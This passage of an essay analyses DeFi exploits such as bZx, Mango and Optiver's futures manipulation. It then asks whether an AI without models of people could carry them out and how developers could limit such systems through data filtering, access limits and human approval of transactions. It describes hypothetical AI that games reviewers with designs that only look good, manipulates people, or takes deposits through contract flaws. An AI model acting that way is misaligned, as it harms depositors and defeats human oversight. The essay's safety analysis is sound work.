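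Several attackers also did not get to enjoy their gains. Medjedovic spent 105 days in custody in Belgrade and is still wanted. The judge overturned Eisenberg's Mango convictions but, according to WilmerHale, found that he had manipulated the price of MNGO. But nobody has publicly identified either bZx attacker, so the cases with named defendants may overstate the risk to attackers.

Theory becomes valuable once someone has the facts. Qin and colleagues used an optimizer to show that both bZx attackers found a target but left much of the money behind because they chose the amounts badly. Better economics would have earned them more, but only because they had already found a target.

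The same knowledge has an honest use in arbitrage, which is open to anyone. Qin and colleagues do not call flash loans good or bad in themselves, but they name two signs of a malicious flash loan: the trader profits from a distortion created within the transaction, and other participants bear the loss. Ordinary arbitrage corrects a price gap that already exists. Many people run programs that look for these gaps, and competition removes most of the profit, whereas an exploit pays much more because few people have found it.

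Only a weaker version of the claim holds. A stranger without credentials, contacts or savings could make a fortune using elementary economics if they first found a contract they could exploit at a profit. That search was expensive, and in Xiao and colleagues' scan the simulated gain barely exceeded the cost of running GPT-5.

### Why theory works so well here

Economists usually get the direction of an effect right and its size roughly right. They can say that a large buy order will push up a share price, but the amount depends on who is watching and what else they know. In DeFi, theory can predict the size of an effect to within a percent or two.

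Qin and colleagues' model of the first bZx attack estimated the attacker's profit at 1,171.70 ETH, less than 2% below the actual amount. The estimate was low because the model left out trading fees and some rounding. For the improved version of the second attack, the model's estimate was within about 1% of the result on a private copy of Ethereum.

The match is so close because the institution is itself a published formula. A bank's lending policy is a document that employees interpret, sometimes badly and sometimes generously. bZx's lending policy was the program that paid out the loans, so no employee had to interpret it. Similarly, the formula in a constant-product pool sets the price rather than approximating it.

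The balances before a transaction are also public, so anyone can calculate every balance after each of its steps, and nobody else can change anything partway through an atomic transaction. Where the formulas are too complicated, an attacker can run the transaction on a private copy of the blockchain and see the result. Qin and colleagues found bZx's limit on deposits this way, at no cost and without alerting anyone.

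They also measured how much the certainty of an atomic transaction is worth. Using about 6.4 million past Ethereum transactions, they simulated an arbitrage of two trades and inserted up to 5,000 other people's transactions between them. With all 5,000 inserted, the average profit fell by $123 in the market for DAI and by less than $2 in the market for MKR. But the reported uncertainty was eleven times the average change for DAI and six times for MKR. On average, then, waiting cost an arbitrageur little, but it made a known profit uncertain.

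Waiting would cost an exploiter more than it did in the simulation, because the inserted transactions were recordings of what people had already done and nobody was responding to the trade. CRV's holders and Aave's liquidators did respond to Eisenberg, and the formulas then stopped predicting the outcome. Theory predicts outcomes closely while programs are the only participants, but becomes less accurate once people have time to act.

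### The same trade in ordinary finance

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) studies AI agents that manage investments in DeFi and lists how their environment differs from the markets in other tests of AI traders. Anyone can launch an agent, its operator can remain pseudonymous, no regulator supervises it, and it can raise capital by selling tokens to the public. Banks and stock exchanges differ on nearly every point that mattered in these cases.

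Identity checks would have hindered Eisenberg most, because a broker would have known that one customer held both of his accounts. They also let a lender know whom to sue.

Delays in stock trading give people time to notice a suspicious trade. Most US stock trades settle one business day later, and a broker can refuse to lend against a position that looks strange. bZx, by contrast, bought WBTC at three times the market price and was left with a bad loan before anyone noticed the trade.

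Payments in ordinary finance are also easier to undo. US stock exchanges can cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices, banks can sometimes recall a transfer, and a court can order a bank to move money. In the Indexed case, a Canadian court froze the tokens but could not move them.

Finally, a bank's records and software are private, so an outsider can't look up which price the bank uses to value its collateral, how much it has left to lend or whether its software skips a check. The outsider also can't copy the bank onto a laptop to rehearse, so every experiment has to take place on the real bank, where a failure may alert the staff.

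These are differences of degree. Hyperliquid's validators chose their own settlement price, and the operators of Cronos rolled their ledger back to before a theft. Price manipulation also happens in ordinary markets, and its economics can be almost identical to those of Eisenberg's manipulation.

In March 2007 traders at Optiver, a Dutch trading firm, tried to move the prices of crude oil, heating oil and gasoline futures on the New York Mercantile Exchange. During the day they agreed to buy or sell futures at whatever the official settlement price turned out to be. Around the close, when the exchange calculated that price, they traded heavily to push it their way. Like Eisenberg, they took a position whose value depended on a price and then moved the price. The CFTC sued in 2008, counting 19 attempts, at least five of them successful, and put the profit at about $1 million. Optiver paid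 $14 million in 2012 to settle the case.

Optiver had capital, staff, trading software and access to the exchange. Its traders repeated the scheme over several weeks and made about 1% of what Eisenberg withdrew from Mango in half an hour. The oil market was far deeper than the market for MNGO, so each attempt moved the price only slightly. The exchange could also trace the orders to the firm and ask it to explain them. An outsider who understood settlement prices equally well could not have used that knowledge without similar resources.

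### Building AI without models of people

AI safety researchers also have reason to care which of these attacks required dealing with people, because one proposal for making powerful AI safer is to keep it ignorant of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urge researchers to put more work into systems that do not learn what people want, approve of or are likely to do. Their concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and they note that most practical safety research builds a model of human preferences into the system from the start.

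Their main argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose an AI designs a transit network for a new city, and the plans look good to reviewers. If the AI has learned what reviewers approve of, it may have produced a design that looks good, which can be easier than producing one that is good. If it knows only about transit, a good appearance is better evidence that the design is good. They compare this to an exam, where a student who has studied past papers can score well without knowing the subject.

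They also worry about mistakes in building the system. An AI that understands people well is close to one that manipulates them, and knowledge of people helps it guess which errors they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. If a badly built system is going to pursue the wrong goal without limit, they would prefer an abstract goal, like solving puzzles.

They admit that such a system may be hard to use well, because somebody has to turn a vague human wish into an exact task that does not mention people. They also admit that even abstract tasks carry traces of the people who set them, and that a system that learns from people may perform better. They do not claim that their arguments are decisive.

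A narrower version of the idea is to train an AI only on science, engineering and mathematics. Critics argue that human feedback is among the best tools for supervising how a system reaches its answers, so a system without it may be harder to control. They also doubt that the system would stay ignorant of people. A sufficiently capable system with its own goals would seek resources, and since people control most of them, it would have a reason to learn about people. One argument for the idea is that a supervisor may find it easier to confirm that a system is not thinking about people at all than that it is thinking about them only in acceptable ways.

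DeFi complicates the reply about resources, because a system could acquire them there without learning about people. The task is also easier to state exactly. "Improve the city's transport" is hard to specify, but "finish with more ether than you started with" is precise, and the ledger records the result. DeFi also weakens the hope that abstract goals are safer, because a system that pursues puzzles could treat a contract's rounding error as one and take other people's deposits by solving it.

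### Which cases needed people

Suppose a system knows mathematics and programming but has learned nothing about human behavior. It can read a blockchain and send transactions to it, and it has a little ether to pay the fees. It would not need anyone's permission to open an account.

An AI system with no model of human psychology could in principle have carried out both bZx attacks and those on Indexed, KyberSwap and Balancer. Every step took place on the blockchain and depended on what programs would do. The first bZx attack left a debt that took two days to pay off, but this only required buying WBTC in small amounts. Kumar and Garrabrant include breaking into secure systems among the tasks that a model of human psychology makes much easier. Such a model helps less when the attacker can test a private copy of the target. Knowing that programmers dismiss small errors might have helped someone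 find Balancer's flaw, but running trades with tiny balances would have exposed it anyway.

Tests of today's AI agents are poor evidence on this point. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 made $45.5 million in simulated profit without having to deal with anyone. But it was trained on vast amounts of human writing, which contain a great deal of information about people, including how programmers think and what earlier attackers did.

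Earlier search programs are a closer match. DeFiPoser and Qin and colleagues' optimizer contained no language and no information about human behavior, and they still found profitable trades. But people had chosen the actions these programs could take. Nobody has shown that a system without human models could choose those actions itself, and *EvoPoC* says that building a working exploit takes deep expertise in DeFi.

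The Mango trade is a mixed case. Of the three exchanges that fed Mango's oracle, only Serum was a program that an anonymous account could use. If the oracle took a plain average, as the CFTC describes, then raising the price on Serum alone to about $0.73 while the other two stayed at $0.0382 would have brought the average to $0.27, just enough to support all the loans. The Serum price would have been harder to sustain, because other traders could have bought MNGO cheaply elsewhere and sold it there. A system would also have needed $10 million to start, and Eisenberg had to negotiate with token holders afterwards over what he could keep.

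The mechanical steps of the Aave and Hyperliquid trades were easier than predicting whether the trades would make money, which depended on what Curve's founder, Egorov, other traders and a handful of validators would do. A system limited to blockchain data could still have learned something about people's behavior from the ledger. Egorov had repeatedly added collateral when CRV fell, and a program could have extrapolated from that without knowing why he did it. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this kind of leak, in which data about an impersonal subject still carries information about people. The ledger would have been little help in predicting what Hyperliquid's validators would do, because they had never before rescued the vault in this way.

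Binance says the thieves who robbed it in October 2026 got in mainly by deceiving its engineers. A system without models of humans could hardly have invented an employer or held a convincing job interview.

Raising money from the public depends on people too. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* found that tokens tied to AI investment agents had fallen 93% on average from their peaks, and that early buyers profited at the expense of later ones. It attributes the earlier rise to excitement about AI. A system that cannot predict such excitement would have to get its capital from smart contracts instead.

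### Withholding facts and withholding access

Developers of a narrow AI system can keep certain knowledge out of its training, or they can keep the system away from certain tools and networks. These two precautions are easy to confuse, but they have very different effects in DeFi.

Removing facts from training data has been tried in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models whose developers filtered out text on dangerous biology so that people who download and alter the models cannot easily restore the knowledge. One version's filter removed only 0.94% of the documents from the main stage of training and 2.02% from a later stage. But a model may still be able to use a missing fact if somebody puts it in the prompt. The version that better resisted this combined strong filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when it moves toward harmful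 output.

Filtering economics out of an AI system would achieve much less, because a system that can do algebra can derive price impact from the contract's rule that x times y stays constant. Qin and colleagues' optimizer maximized one number under some limits, with no concept of manipulation built in, and its solution was to push the price of sUSD to nearly four times its market value.

Removing accounts of past exploits might help more, because a system learns from them where to look. In Peng and colleagues' tests, agents did much better on older flaws than on 22 attacks from after their training, although the older ones may also have been easier. No filter can withhold the specific facts, because many of the contracts that matter will be written after training ends, and a system that can read the blockchain will find their code and balances there. The blockchain then supplies the missing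 facts at the moment of use, as the attacker's prompt does in the biology case.

A system without a connection to a blockchain can study a contract only if somebody pastes it in. A system that can read the blockchain but not send transactions can find a trade and work out the amounts, but a person has to decide whether to use it. Restricting access protects against a system that acts on its own, but not against a user who wants the money and sends the transaction.

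Developers could also let a system propose transactions and have a person approve each one. Public blockchains make that review unusually reliable, since the reviewer can run the transaction on a private copy and see who gains and who loses before it takes effect. The reviewer could check for Qin and colleagues' two marks of a malicious trade without relying on the system's explanation, which would provide the kind of independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant want. This review would work best for atomic transactions, because a trade like the one on Mango looks harmless at every step until the withdrawals begin.

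Partial access is hard to enforce because a public contract accepts transactions from any account, whereas a bank turns away customers it cannot identify. To send a transaction, an AI system needs only a few dollars in ether and a connection that can deliver a signed message to one of the network's computers. The people who run the system therefore have to block any transactions they don't want it to make.
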